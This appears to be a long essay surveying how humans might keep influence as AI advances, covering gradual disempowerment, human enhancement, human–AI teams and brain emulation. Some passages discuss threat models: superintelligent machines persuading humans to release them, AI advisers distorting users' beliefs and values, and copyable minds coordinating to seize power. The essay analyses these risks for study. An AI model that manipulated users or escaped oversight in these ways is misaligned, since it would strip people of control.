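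Norway is the hopeful case. It has saved over $1.7 trillion of oil money, or about $300,000 per person, and its guideline is to spend about 3 percent of that a year, or some $9,000 per person. It was already a stable democracy with capable, honest officials when it found oil in 1969. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objects on the forum LessWrong that Norway and the Congo, another of Drago and Laine's examples, differ in too many ways to show that institutions made the difference. That's a fair criticism of comparing those two countries, but less so of research that compares countries before and after they discovered oil.

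The larger gap in the evidence is that Norway still needs its citizens' work. Most of the state's revenue comes from sources other than oil, and people do nearly all the country's work. Norway shows that a democracy can survive a windfall, but no country has yet tested whether a democracy can survive when it no longer needs its citizens' labour.

### Slow adoption and people in charge

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect institutions to keep needing people. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which changed almost everything but took decades. A new method first has to become a product, then people have to learn to use it, and finally organizations and laws have to adapt. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric ones until they had rearranged the factory floor around the assembly line and changed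 how they hired and trained workers, which took about forty years.

They also expect work to change in people's favour, with more and more of it consisting of controlling AI, as a crane operator controls a machine that does the lifting. In the keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan gives a reason for companies to want this. His team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy had risen sharply while reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that gets 70 percent of tasks right is useful if it always succeeds at the same 70 percent, but much less useful if any task may fail without warning. Companies that have to answer for mistakes will therefore keep people in charge out of self-interest. If so, institutions would still need people to take responsibility even when they no longer needed their labour, and this would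 give people some implicit control over them.

Narayanan thinks a world in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would already be a catastrophe for dignity and democracy, whether or not the systems were aligned (had the goals their makers intended). He disagrees with those who treat this future as inevitable, and thinks policy and politics can prevent it.

How much time they have depends on how fast AI spreads, and the two camps disagree even about how fast it is spreading now. Scott Alexander disputes the claim that it is spreading slowly in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that headline figures are misleading. Most American doctors in one survey used AI, but this included using it to transcribe notes. Only 12 percent asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis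 in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. Nearly a year after ChatGPT gained reasoning models, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on a given day.

Those figures are now old, and people who work closest to AI, such as OpenAI's researchers, have since adopted it much faster. The guide also concedes that the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, and METR's findings at Anthropic make that concession more serious than it was in 2025. Hospitals and ministries may still adopt AI slowly, but they will be buying from companies that adopt it quickly.

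Slow adoption by itself only postpones gradual disempowerment, so the argument about control matters more. A crane operator can see the load, but an official in a benefits office where AI makes 5,000 decisions a day can review only 50 of them, or 1 percent. Random checks can still turn up errors quickly. If 2 percent of decisions are wrong, the official has a 64 percent chance of drawing at least one wrong decision on the first day and is almost certain to draw one within a week. The checks fail when the official can't tell that a decision is wrong, which becomes more likely as the decisions get harder and the official gets out of practice.

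Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi (2026) give a different reason for doubt in *AI as Social Technology*. They think it's a mistake to see language models as agents in the making. In their view, models are more like markets or bureaucracies, which reorganize relations among people, and offer no prospect of a "truly post-human bureaucracy". This is a stronger objection to stories of AI seizing power than to gradual disempowerment, which doesn't require machines with motives. Markets have no motives either, but competition from power looms still destroyed the livelihoods of Britain's handloom weavers.

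### Advisers who could sound the alarm

People with good AI advisers should be harder to sideline than any earlier population. An adviser could read every bill, point out any clause that would reduce its user's influence, find a million others with the same complaint, and draft terms they would all accept. If AI systems do what their users want, and those users want to keep their power, it's hard to see how they could lose it without noticing.

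But noticing where automation is leading may not be enough. Even if every company in an industry knew exactly, any company that held back alone could still lose its customers. Advisers would help only if they helped people make enforceable agreements, and enforcement usually requires a government that still listens to those people.

Dependence on the adviser can also be a way of losing control. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) measures this as

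loss = what the person could have achieved with no adviser − what the person can now expect to secure by their own choices

with both amounts judged by the person's original goals. Someone who could have reached 10 alone and can now count on only 7 has lost 3. Helpful advice reduces the loss. But under the model's assumptions, as the adviser's influence grows, people who decide to ignore its advice can achieve less and less, even though their goals haven't changed. A fixed limit on the adviser's influence also limits this part of the loss. The model leaves out advisers that change what people want.

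Some real advisers may be doing that. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that users might come away with a distorted view of reality, value judgments that weren't their own, or plans that went against their values. Merely taking advice didn't count as a problem. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but at 100 million conversations a day, even a rate of one in ten thousand would mean 10,000 cases daily. Users rated the more worrying conversations higher than others, so training an adviser to please customers may make it worse at protecting them.

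### Whether voters would act in time

People still have votes, jobs and the ability to strike, and could use them to secure their position before they lose them. They would also notice if automation put millions out of work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including Kulveit and colleagues', for assuming that technical progress continues without interruption. Angry voters could interrupt it by electing a government that restricts AI.

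The time available depends heavily on speed, the question Narayanan and Kapoor raise. If institutions' need for human work fell by 5 percent a year, it would halve in about fourteen years, long enough for three national elections in most democracies. At 20 percent a year, it would halve in about three years, and some countries wouldn't hold a national election in that time. Voters might also see little to object to in the early years, when their leverage would be greatest, because services may be cheap and share prices rising.

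Alaska is a small test of whether voters can keep benefits they have secured. The state has paid each resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 1999 more than 80 percent of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government. But in 2016, when oil prices were low, the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. It is encouraging that Alaskans have defended their share for over forty years, but the state still needed its residents throughout that time.

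### Measuring influence and keeping it

A warning would be easier to act on if we could measure how much influence people have left. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output separately from the shares of labour and capital, and also tracking its part in making culture and law. Anthropic has published one of the few figures of this kind, which measures how much of its AI research its own models lead. But that figure covers only one company's research and doesn't show whether the people supervising the work could have changed its direction.

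*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes a scale from 0, where people have no meaningful influence, to 1, where they have strong influence. There is no data for it yet. The scale distinguishes having little influence now from having lost every realistic means of getting it back, which are easy to confuse. People could retain all their formal powers in either condition. A single number also doesn't show who has the influence, so a country in which five executives direct all the AI might score well.

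*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* argues that Kulveit and colleagues assume too favourable a starting point for any such measure. If institutions already serve people poorly and the public already struggles to agree on facts, the feedback meant to correct mistakes may be too weak to rely on.

Proposals for preserving human influence would mostly strengthen explicit controls. Kulveit and colleagues discuss taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of important decisions and making democratic institutions more responsive. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* calls for permanent citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen by lot. Ireland convened a temporary assembly of 99 citizens before its 2018 referendum on abortion. Ordinary people can handle difficult subjects when they have months to study them, but an assembly has only as much power as the government agrees to give it.

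Drago and Laine also want to preserve the implicit controls. Besides preventing AI catastrophes and strengthening democracy, they propose spreading AI's abilities widely, so that people who use it remain productive and institutions still have a reason to invest in them. That can work only while a person with an AI system accomplishes more than the system would alone.

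## Enhanced humans and human–machine teams: whether people could keep pace

Making people more capable could keep them useful alongside AI for longer. Buterin wants governments to force technology to spread. He also wants human abilities to grow, because he doubts that people as they are now could stay in charge of even well-behaved superintelligence.

### The case for merging with machines

Buterin's essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) discusses science fiction in which superintelligent machines take orders from biological humans. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, reported his view that such a balance would be extremely unstable. The humans would know less and reason less well than the machines, so civilizations that left decisions to machines would outperform those that insisted on human control. The machines might also persuade people to free them. In a passage quoted in physicist Michael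 Nielsen's *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), Buterin imagines an adult who is legally the slave of an eight-year-old. Given enough time to talk, the adult could probably persuade the child to sign a release.

Buterin therefore proposes connecting people much more closely to AI. Direct links between brains and computers could cut the time each exchange takes from seconds to milliseconds. Later, people might alter the brain's biology and eventually move minds wholly onto computers. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he argued that if superintelligence is going to run the world, it should be human superintelligence. He wasn't sure how to achieve this and suggested exploring about ten routes at once.

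Elon Musk, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, worries more about the speed of communication. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk* (2024), he describes Neuralink's long-term aim as a symbiosis of humans and AI. He says that even for a friendly AI, if it communicated at trillions of bits a second, talking to people would be like talking to a tree. In an earlier interview, Axios' *Elon Musk*, he gives another reason to worry, which is that AI might push humans into small habitats, as humans did to other primates after becoming much smarter than them.

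Musk also suggests that people could supply AI with a purpose. The brain's cortex does the planning, while the older limbic system produces drives such as hunger. The cortex is much smarter, yet it works mostly to satisfy those drives. If the comparison to AI and people is right, enhancement is less urgent than Musk thinks, because the limbic system keeps its influence without matching the cortex's speed. But the cortex and limbic system are parts of one body and can't survive apart, whereas an AI system has no such tie to people.

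Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin, doubted that merging humans with AI would work. He thought dangerous AI might arrive years before any implant good enough to matter. He also argued that the human part would slow the AI down, much as building a plane around a bird would slow the plane. The competition that makes companies adopt AI would also push them to drop the human part, unless governments banned AI that worked without a human.

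Buterin replied that flying is easy to specify, while success in the world depends a good deal on politics, for which human brains evolved. He added that developers train AI on text and video that people made, so they are already building AI around people, like a plane around a bird. This training explains why AI is like people better than it explains why AI would keep needing them, since a model that has learned from a book no longer needs the author.

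### Choosing among embryos

In IVF, doctors usually fertilize several eggs and transfer one embryo to the womb. Parents who want a cleverer child can have a laboratory calculate a polygenic score from each embryo's DNA, then choose the embryo with the highest score. The score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants, which researchers estimate by comparing the DNA of very large numbers of people with their test results or years of schooling.

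The expected gain in IQ points, compared with picking an embryo at random, is roughly

gain = *i* × 15 × √(*R*² ÷ 2)

Here *i* is how far the best embryo's score should exceed the average, in standard deviations. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ in the population, and *R*² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score predicts. The formula halves *R*² because embryos from the same parents have about half as much genetic variation as unrelated people.

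In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Shulman and Bostrom in effect assumed that scores would one day predict half the variation. The first column of gains below shows their estimates, and the other two show the results of the same formula for weaker scores.

| Embryos to choose from | Score predicts 50% | Score predicts 15% | Score predicts 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 2.3 points | 1.3 points |
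| 10 | 11.5 points | 6.3 points | 3.6 points |
| 100 | 18.8 points | 10.3 points | 5.9 points |
| 1,000 | 24.3 points | 13.3 points | 7.7 points |

Going from ten embryos to a hundred adds much less than the first ten did, and a cycle of IVF rarely produces even ten usable embryos. More accurate genetic scores help more than extra embryos. Ehud Karavani, Shai Carmi and colleagues calculated in 2019 that selecting embryos with the scores then available would raise a child's IQ by about 2.5 points on average. They also found that in most of the large families they studied with grown children, the child with the highest genetic score for height wasn't the tallest.

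Companies have been more optimistic. The Guardian reported in 2024 that an American start-up, Heliospect Genomics, was offering to test 100 embryos for up to $50,000 and promising a gain of more than six IQ points. That is close to the table's estimate for 100 embryos and a genetic score that predicts IQ only weakly. The real gain could be smaller, because these scores partly reflect the homes that parents with those genes provide, and a couple's embryos would all grow up in the same home.

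Many parents would welcome a gain of a few points, but it would arrive slowly. A child from an embryo chosen in December 2026 would be born in 2027 and turn 20 in 2047. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in the year the child is born. If each training cycle takes three months to a year, AI developers would complete between 20 and 80 cycles by the time the child turns 20.

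Shulman and Bostrom also considered a way to shorten the generations. Scientists would grow eggs and sperm from the stem cells of a selected embryo, combine them into new embryos, select again and repeat, so that several generations passed in the laboratory within a few years. Five rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos might raise IQ by up to 65 points, and ten rounds by up to 130. When they wrote, growing eggs this way had worked in mice but not in people. A gain of 130 points would also put a person so far beyond anyone who has ever lived that the prediction may mean little. The resulting child would still need two decades to grow up.

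The other possibility is to delay AI progress. In *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, Cortese proposes keeping humans and AI roughly equal by raising human intelligence before each new step of AI self-improvement. Every developer would have to accept this, and each step would take as long as the enhancement did. Even the ambitious deal in *AI 2040* would delay superintelligence only from 2030 to 2040, which is half a human generation. Children selected at the start of the delay would be nine or ten when it ended.

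### Brain implants and the speed of thought

It is too late for adults to choose better genes. Drugs act within hours, but a 2020 review by Carl Roberts and colleagues found that two of the best-known, modafinil and methylphenidate, only slightly improved healthy adults' test results. Implants are a more ambitious approach.

In January 2024 a surgeon opened the skull of Noland Arbaugh, a 29-year-old man paralysed from the neck down, and a robot sewed fine electrode threads into the part of his brain that controls movement. This first Neuralink implant lets Arbaugh move a computer cursor by thinking about it, as Vance describes in *The Merge*. More than 30 people had joined the company's studies by November 2026, when the American regulator allowed Neuralink to begin what the company calls the country's first pivotal trial of an implanted brain–computer interface. Such a trial tests whether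 a device is safe and effective enough to sell. Permission for the trial isn't approval of the implant, as Silverman notes in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. All the studies in Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* are for people who are paralysed, can't speak or have lost their sight.

Engineers measure the speed of an interface in bits per second, where one bit answers a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Neuralink reported in 2024 that Arbaugh had reached 8 bits a second with the cursor, against about 10 for its engineers using a mouse. Musk said that year that implants might reach a megabit a second in about five years, 125,000 times Arbaugh's rate. Implants that decode attempted speech are no faster by this measure. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford turned one patient's attempted speech into text at 62 words a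 minute, with about a quarter of the words wrong. At five letters a word and one bit a letter, that is about 5 bits a second before subtracting the errors.

Healthy people don't seem to be much faster than this. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour in general runs at about 10 bits a second. An expert typist manages 120 words a minute, or 10 letters a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Finger speed isn't the main limit, because the same typist slows down sharply when copying random letters.

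In blindfolded Rubik's cube competitions, people study the cube before they put on the blindfold, so perception can be timed separately from the solving. A scrambled cube can be in about 2^65 positions, so learning its position means taking in 65 bits. One champion studied the cube for 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits a second, and then took about as long to solve it. The rate is about 18 bits a second for memorizing a shuffled pack of cards at record speed, and about 10 for playing the computer game *StarCraft* professionally. The senses, by comparison, gather around a billion bits a second.

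Some activities look faster, such as speech, which Zheng and Meister list at 39 bits a second, and reading, at 28 to 45. Much of this difference may come from how researchers count bits. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) used a language model to measure how surprising each word of English conversation is, given the words before it, and got 13 bits a second.

If thought is this slow, a faster connection would soon have little more to transmit. Meister told Scientific American that even a direct link to a computer wouldn't get Musk past the limit. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) explains why adding electrodes may bring smaller and smaller gains. More electrodes record more brain activity, but software can decode only some of it, and the user wants to express only some of what is decoded. The brain also prepares words that a person decides not to say, so either the user or the implant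 has to select the intended message. If the implant did this without the user's agreement, it would be speaking for the user.

Other neuroscientists think the limit is real but applies more narrowly. Britton Sauerbrei called the finding "airtight" for conscious tasks, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). But he and Andrew Pruszynski argue that it leaves out unconscious control of movement. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarizes their view that this control occupies most of the central nervous system's neurons. Paradromics, which makes implants and so has an interest in the answer, objects that complex actions involve continuous feedback between the senses and the muscles, and that 10 bits a second may not capture the full range of human experience.

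These are good reasons to expect that a fast implant could move a robotic arm gracefully, but much weaker reasons to expect that it could speed up the judgement people would need to supervise AI. People might still have a quicker inner stream of thought that speech and typing hold back. Nobody knows whether they do because, as Jiang acknowledges, nearly all the measurements come from people acting through their bodies.

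Musk has since put the human peak at about 100 bits a second, the Chinese business news site 每经网 reported in *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026). He argued that faster human communication would also help keep AI aligned with people. But even at a tenth of that speed, people can give important orders. A jury's verdict of guilty or not guilty is a single bit, and the slow part is understanding the evidence. If each of the 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem wrote one 500-word report, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 333 hours to read them all. An implant could deliver all the reports in a second, but they would take just as long to understand.

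Jiang doubts that an implant could write understanding straight into the brain, at least for physical skills. A pianist's skill depends on the pianist's own hands, hearing and habits of correcting mistakes, so copying one brain's activity into another wouldn't produce it. Brain stimulation might still speed up practice. Jiang leaves open whether purely factual knowledge would be easier to transfer.

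### When a person improves on the machine

People can also team up with AI without an implant, as when a doctor asks a model for a second opinion. Researchers call it complementarity when a team does better than either member alone. This happens only if the members make different mistakes and the team can tell whose answer to use.

Suppose an AI system answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and a person answers 70 correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, the results are, on average, as follows.

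| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 63 | 7 |
| Person wrong | 27 | 3 |

A perfect team would get 97 right, since both the person and the AI are wrong on only 3 questions. But they disagree on 34 questions, of which the AI gets 27 right and the person 7. If they settled disagreements by tossing a coin, they would get 80 right on average, ten fewer than the AI alone. Even if the person correctly overruled the AI on all 7, the team would beat the AI alone only if the person wrongly overruled it on fewer than 7 of the other 27.

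Improving on an AI's answers gets harder as the AI improves. If the AI answers 99 of every 100 questions correctly, the person can correct fewer than one mistake on average, but has nearly 30 chances to spoil a correct answer. If the person also tends to make the same mistakes as the AI, they can add even less.

In 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online chess tournament open to any combination of people and computers. They used three ordinary computers and beat grandmasters who also had computer help, largely because they knew which program to trust in which kind of position. The former world champion Garry Kasparov concluded that a good process could matter more than either a strong player or a strong machine. For some years writers on automation cited such teams as a model for the future of work.

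A person working with a chess program could outplay a program alone for perhaps a decade or two after Kasparov lost to the computer Deep Blue in 1997. As the programs improved, mistakes that a person could correct became rare. Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move, still allows computer help, but nearly all games in recent world championship finals have been draws.

Nielsen finds a more hopeful example in chess, where computers have been far better than people for years yet show no sign of taking over the world championship. That is because the organizers don't let them enter and fans want to watch people. A law firm competing with an automated rival has no organizer to keep the rival out, although some of its clients may also prefer people.

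Chess is an unusually tidy task, so evidence from other work matters more. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, that had tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the teams did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. That second gap was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations. Compared with the better of the two, teams tended to do worse at making decisions, such as spotting fake reviews, and better at creating things, such as text and images, though only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks. Adding the AI usually helped when people were better to begin with, but adding people usually hurt when the AI was better.

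Those experiments mostly tested AI that is now very old, but newer experiments in medicine fit the same pattern. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2025) gave 92 doctors written cases and asked how they would manage the patients. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors with ordinary reference sources, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. In a trial of diagnosis the same year, Selin Everett and colleagues tested an AI system they had designed to collaborate with clinicians. Clinicians were right 75 percent of the time with ordinary sources and 82 to 85 percent with the AI, while the AI alone was right 90 percent of the time. The difference between the teams and the AI alone wasn't statistically significant, so the clinicians may not have reduced the AI's accuracy, but there was no sign that they improved it.

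People without training can do much worse with an AI's help than the AI does alone. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2026) described medical situations to nearly 1,300 members of the British public and asked them to work out what might be wrong. The language models alone named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 35 percent, no better than a group using whatever they would normally use at home. Some users of the models left out important symptoms, and some didn't act on correct suggestions.

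Better training and design could recover part of that loss. Written cases also leave out things doctors do well, such as examining a patient or noticing that the patient is hiding something. But these are advantages in gathering information, and they may shrink as cameras, sensors and patients' own conversations with AI systems gather more of it. People who check AI all day can also lose the skill they need to check it well, as may have happened to the Polish colonoscopists.

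Even when an AI is more accurate than people, they can still contribute their own judgment of what matters to them. For example, only the patient can decide whether six extra months of life are worth a painful operation, so a hospital that wants to serve patients will always need to ask them. But this keeps people involved only as long as the hospital cares about their answer, and nothing about the arrangement ensures that it will.

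### Rule by the enhanced

If enhancement worked well, enhanced people could themselves become rulers. A small average advantage can greatly increase a group's share of the highest scorers. Suppose a tenth of all children gained 10 IQ points through selection. They would make up about 45 percent of everyone with an IQ above 145. If only one child in a hundred gained the same advantage, these children would make up about 7 percent, too few to rule a country through intelligence alone.

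Implants could divide people more quickly, since adults could buy them. Musk told Fridman that people with fast implants could communicate with one another in new ways, but that people without them couldn't absorb the signals fast enough. Enhanced people might therefore find it easiest to work with each other, and unenhanced colleagues could miss most of the conversation. A faster channel would also help a small group coordinate, and Schelling's example of the mob shows that coordination can matter more than numbers. Enhanced people could also be as cruel or ambitious as anyone else, and better at getting what they want.

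Buterin recognizes that implants could give powerful people a further advantage, and that a device able to read from and write to the brain is dangerous in the wrong hands. He would like a security-focused open-source movement, rather than private companies, to lead the work. Nielsen doubts this would be enough. Anyone may modify an open-source web browser, but hardly anyone has the skill or the time, so most people take what the toolmakers give them. Browser users can at least close the program, while people who depend on an implant to keep their jobs would be in a much weaker position against whoever writes its updates.

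Philosophers have asked whether enhanced people would also be entitled to rule. Nicholas Agar argues that radical enhancement could create "post-persons", beings with a higher moral status than ours. Most people think it can be right to sacrifice a rat to save a person, but not a person to save a rat. In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?* (2013), Agar suggests that post-persons might similarly be right to sacrifice ordinary people in an emergency, for instance in medical experiments. He concludes that it would be wrong to create post-persons because ordinary people would be harmed.

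Allen Buchanan thinks a moral status higher than a person's is unlikely to exist. In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), he treats personhood as a threshold: anyone who can understand reasons and be accountable for acting on them has full moral status. Being better at this doesn't add more, just as a brilliant judge has no greater right to life than an average plumber. Agar can reply that people might be unable to imagine what they lack compared with a post-person, as a rat can't understand what it lacks compared with a person. This makes a higher status hard to rule out, but it isn't much evidence that one exists.

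Buchanan's more practical worry is that equal status may not bring equal rights. Children have the same moral status as adults, but they can't vote or sign most contracts because adults consider them incompetent. If enhanced people redesigned work and politics around their own abilities, they might come to see everyone else as incompetent too. They could sincerely say that they were protecting the unenhanced from decisions too complicated for them, even if they still regarded them as moral equals.

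In *Beyond Humanity?* (2011), Buchanan gives reasons to expect the gap to close. Many enhancements, like literacy and mobile phones, are more valuable when more people have them. Governments also gain from a more productive population, so they would have an incentive to subsidize enhancements as they do schools and vaccines. Buchanan also proposes an international body that could speed up the spread of valuable inventions. Prices do often fall, but the argument about subsidies relies on the same incentive that Drago and Laine expect AI to remove. A government that gets its income from machines has little to gain from paying for cleverer citizens. Enhancement would then spread mainly because voters demanded it or because the people who already had it chose to share it.

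## Emulated human minds as a rival or an ally

Nobody can copy a biological brain, even an enhanced one, and it takes two decades to grow. An emulation would have neither limit. Some people therefore hope that emulations could let humanity keep up with AI, while others expect them to displace biological humans.

### What an emulation requires

To emulate a brain, researchers need a scan of its structure, a model of how its cells behave and a computer large enough to run the model. The result should behave as the brain does, and for the same reasons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) contrasts an emulation with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The language model may imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably make up an answer. An emulation would either have the memory or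 know that it was gone.

The scan has to reveal the connectome, the map of the brain's neurons and the synapses that connect them. Researchers usually cut a preserved brain into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph each slice with an electron microscope and use software to trace every neuron from slice to slice. People then correct the software's mistakes. The process destroys the brain, and the pictures show little of the chemistry that determines how each synapse works.

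Wiring alone doesn't determine how a cell responds, so researchers also need recordings from living brains. The best recordings from the worm *C. elegans* cover only about half of its 302 neurons, for a few minutes. A model also needs the rules by which synapses change as the brain learns. The LessWrong post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) points out that nobody can watch a synapse change over days in an intact brain, because the methods with enough resolution to show it destroy the tissue. Without these rules, an emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't form new memories.

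### Where the work stands

The largest brain map so far covers the 166,000 neurons in the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced it in September in *A connectomics milestone*. It took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, an announcement by MRC LMB, one of the laboratories involved.

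| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped so far | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | All of it, in about ten worms | Crawling and other basic movements |
| Fruit fly | About 166,000 | Brain and nerve cord, in both sexes | Some responses involved in feeding and grooming |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, corrected map still to come | Some eye movements and responses to moving surroundings |
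| Mouse | 70 million | A cubic millimetre, or 0.2 percent of the brain | Small regions of the cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | A cubic millimetre, mostly uncorrected | Rough activity, with guessed wiring |

Mapping a cubic millimetre of mouse brain took more than 150 scientists over seven years, according to NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception*. A human brain has more than a million times that volume.

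Models built on these maps are easy to overrate. In March 2026, *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026), by the head of the start-up Eon Systems, claimed 91 percent "behavior accuracy" for a simulated fly brain that controlled a virtual body. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, objected in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that the virtual body already contained routines for walking and grooming, so the brain model only had to switch them on. In a separate project that began before Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected a worm's wiring to a virtual fly and trained the combination to walk. A virtual fly's ability to walk is therefore poor evidence that its brain model works like a fly's brain. Eon's head of engineering agreed in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that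 the company's fly was "not a full blown copy".

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated a human-scale network of 86 billion neurons on 14,000 GPUs, the chips that also run AI. Simulating five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. Schons explains in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the researchers had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells. Nobody has yet read a complex memory from a brain map, and Carboncopies describes a planned $100,000 prize for the first team to do it.

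Mapping the brains of small animals has recently cost about $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Schons expects automation to cut the price enormously, and estimates that a convincing mouse emulation will cost about $1 billion in the 2030s and the first human emulation will cost tens of billions by the late 2040s. But the human project, Schons says, could easily cost ten times as much and take another 20 to 50 years. A neuroscientist working on the mouse map said of mapping a human brain, "We are not going there anytime soon" (The New York Times, 2025).

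The first human emulation would probably combine data from many brains, so it wouldn't be a copy of any one person. Copying a specific person, including their memories, is harder, and Schons gives no date for it.

### A world of cheap copies

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) works out what might happen if emulations, or "ems", became cheap before anyone built other AI of human ability. As long as a copy earns more than it costs to run, someone can profit by making another, so wages fall toward the cost of hardware and energy. Hanson expects almost all wages to end up within a factor of four of that cost once about 1,000 scanned people are competing for jobs.

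Competition would also concentrate most work among copies of very few people. Suppose any copy costs $6 an hour to run, and the best accountant completes 12 tax returns in that time while the second best completes 10. If competition drives the price down to 50 cents a return, copies of the best accountant earn just enough to cover their running costs. Copies of the second best earn only $5 an hour and can't pay for their hardware. Across all jobs, Hanson expects most wages to go to copies of the 1,000 most productive people, or about one person in eight million.

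A typical em would think 1,000 times as fast as a person, and the economy would double every few weeks. Biological humans couldn't compete for work, but they could live comfortably on investments. If the economy doubled once a month, $10,000 that kept pace with it would become about $41 million within a year. People who began with no investments would get no such return. Even the rich would rely on ems to keep respecting their property, and ems would experience each human year as a thousand years. Bostrom and Shulman calculated that at this speed people could face an upheaval every five weeks.

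The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), asked why ems wouldn't mostly be copies of the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics who serve their employers without complaint. Hanson also expects workaholics, but ones as exceptional as billionaires and heads of state. Ems with a head of state's ambition might want power for themselves, whereas docile ems would make their owners powerful.

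Hanson also assumes that other AI will be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive. That now looks wrong, since AI agents have solved a famous problem in mathematics while no emulation can yet match a fly. His argument about wages still applies to any mind that is cheap to copy.

### Copies that act as one

Ems could become much more powerful if they stopped caring about their individual survival. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related ems that will sacrifice themselves for shared aims, as ants do for their colony.

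A superorganism could save an emulation at its most alert moment, start a fresh copy from that moment for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. No copy would get tired or bored, and Shulman thinks this could multiply output several times. The superorganism could also improve its teaching methods through the copying, testing and deletion that Sotala describes. Emulations that wanted to go on living would resist both practices, so in a free market they would earn less and eventually be unable to pay for their hardware.

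Some people may already hold views that would make deletion acceptable to them. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Someone who believes this might regard deletion after an hour's work as forgetting the hour. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts death for a country. Even an emulation that cared only about its own future copies would want them to care about one another, since it would value them all equally.

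Deterrence would work badly against such a group. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other in a surprise attack but certain to lose 90 percent of its own population in retaliation. If the attacker's population were separate individuals, each would face a 90 percent chance of death. A superorganism would mainly lose hardware, and if it could double what remained every three weeks, it would be back to full size in about ten weeks. A third power could take advantage of that recovery period, so the danger is greatest when there are only two powers.

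Superorganisms might also find it easier to make peace. Testers could examine a saved copy exhaustively. Every later copy would start with the same loyalties and be deleted before experience changed them. Two rival groups could send joint teams of such copies to inspect each other's territory, then regularly reset the inspectors so that they carried no military secrets home. Many groups could combine this way into a singleton, which might protect a liberal constitution or enforce a permanent tyranny. Biological humans couldn't join on equal terms because human inspectors can't be reset.

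Other minds could do this too. *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (Shulman, 2010) applied the argument to intelligent software in general. An AI developer wouldn't even need to find a person willing to be deleted.

### Human values at machine speed

Many supporters of emulation see it as a way for people to keep up with AI. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* quotes Eon's stated aim as "Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence." An emulated person would start with human values, so nobody would have to work out how to train them into a machine. Even *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that an emulation would be "mostly-aligned" in a sense, but it warns that an uploaded human would be very powerful and disconnected from humanity.

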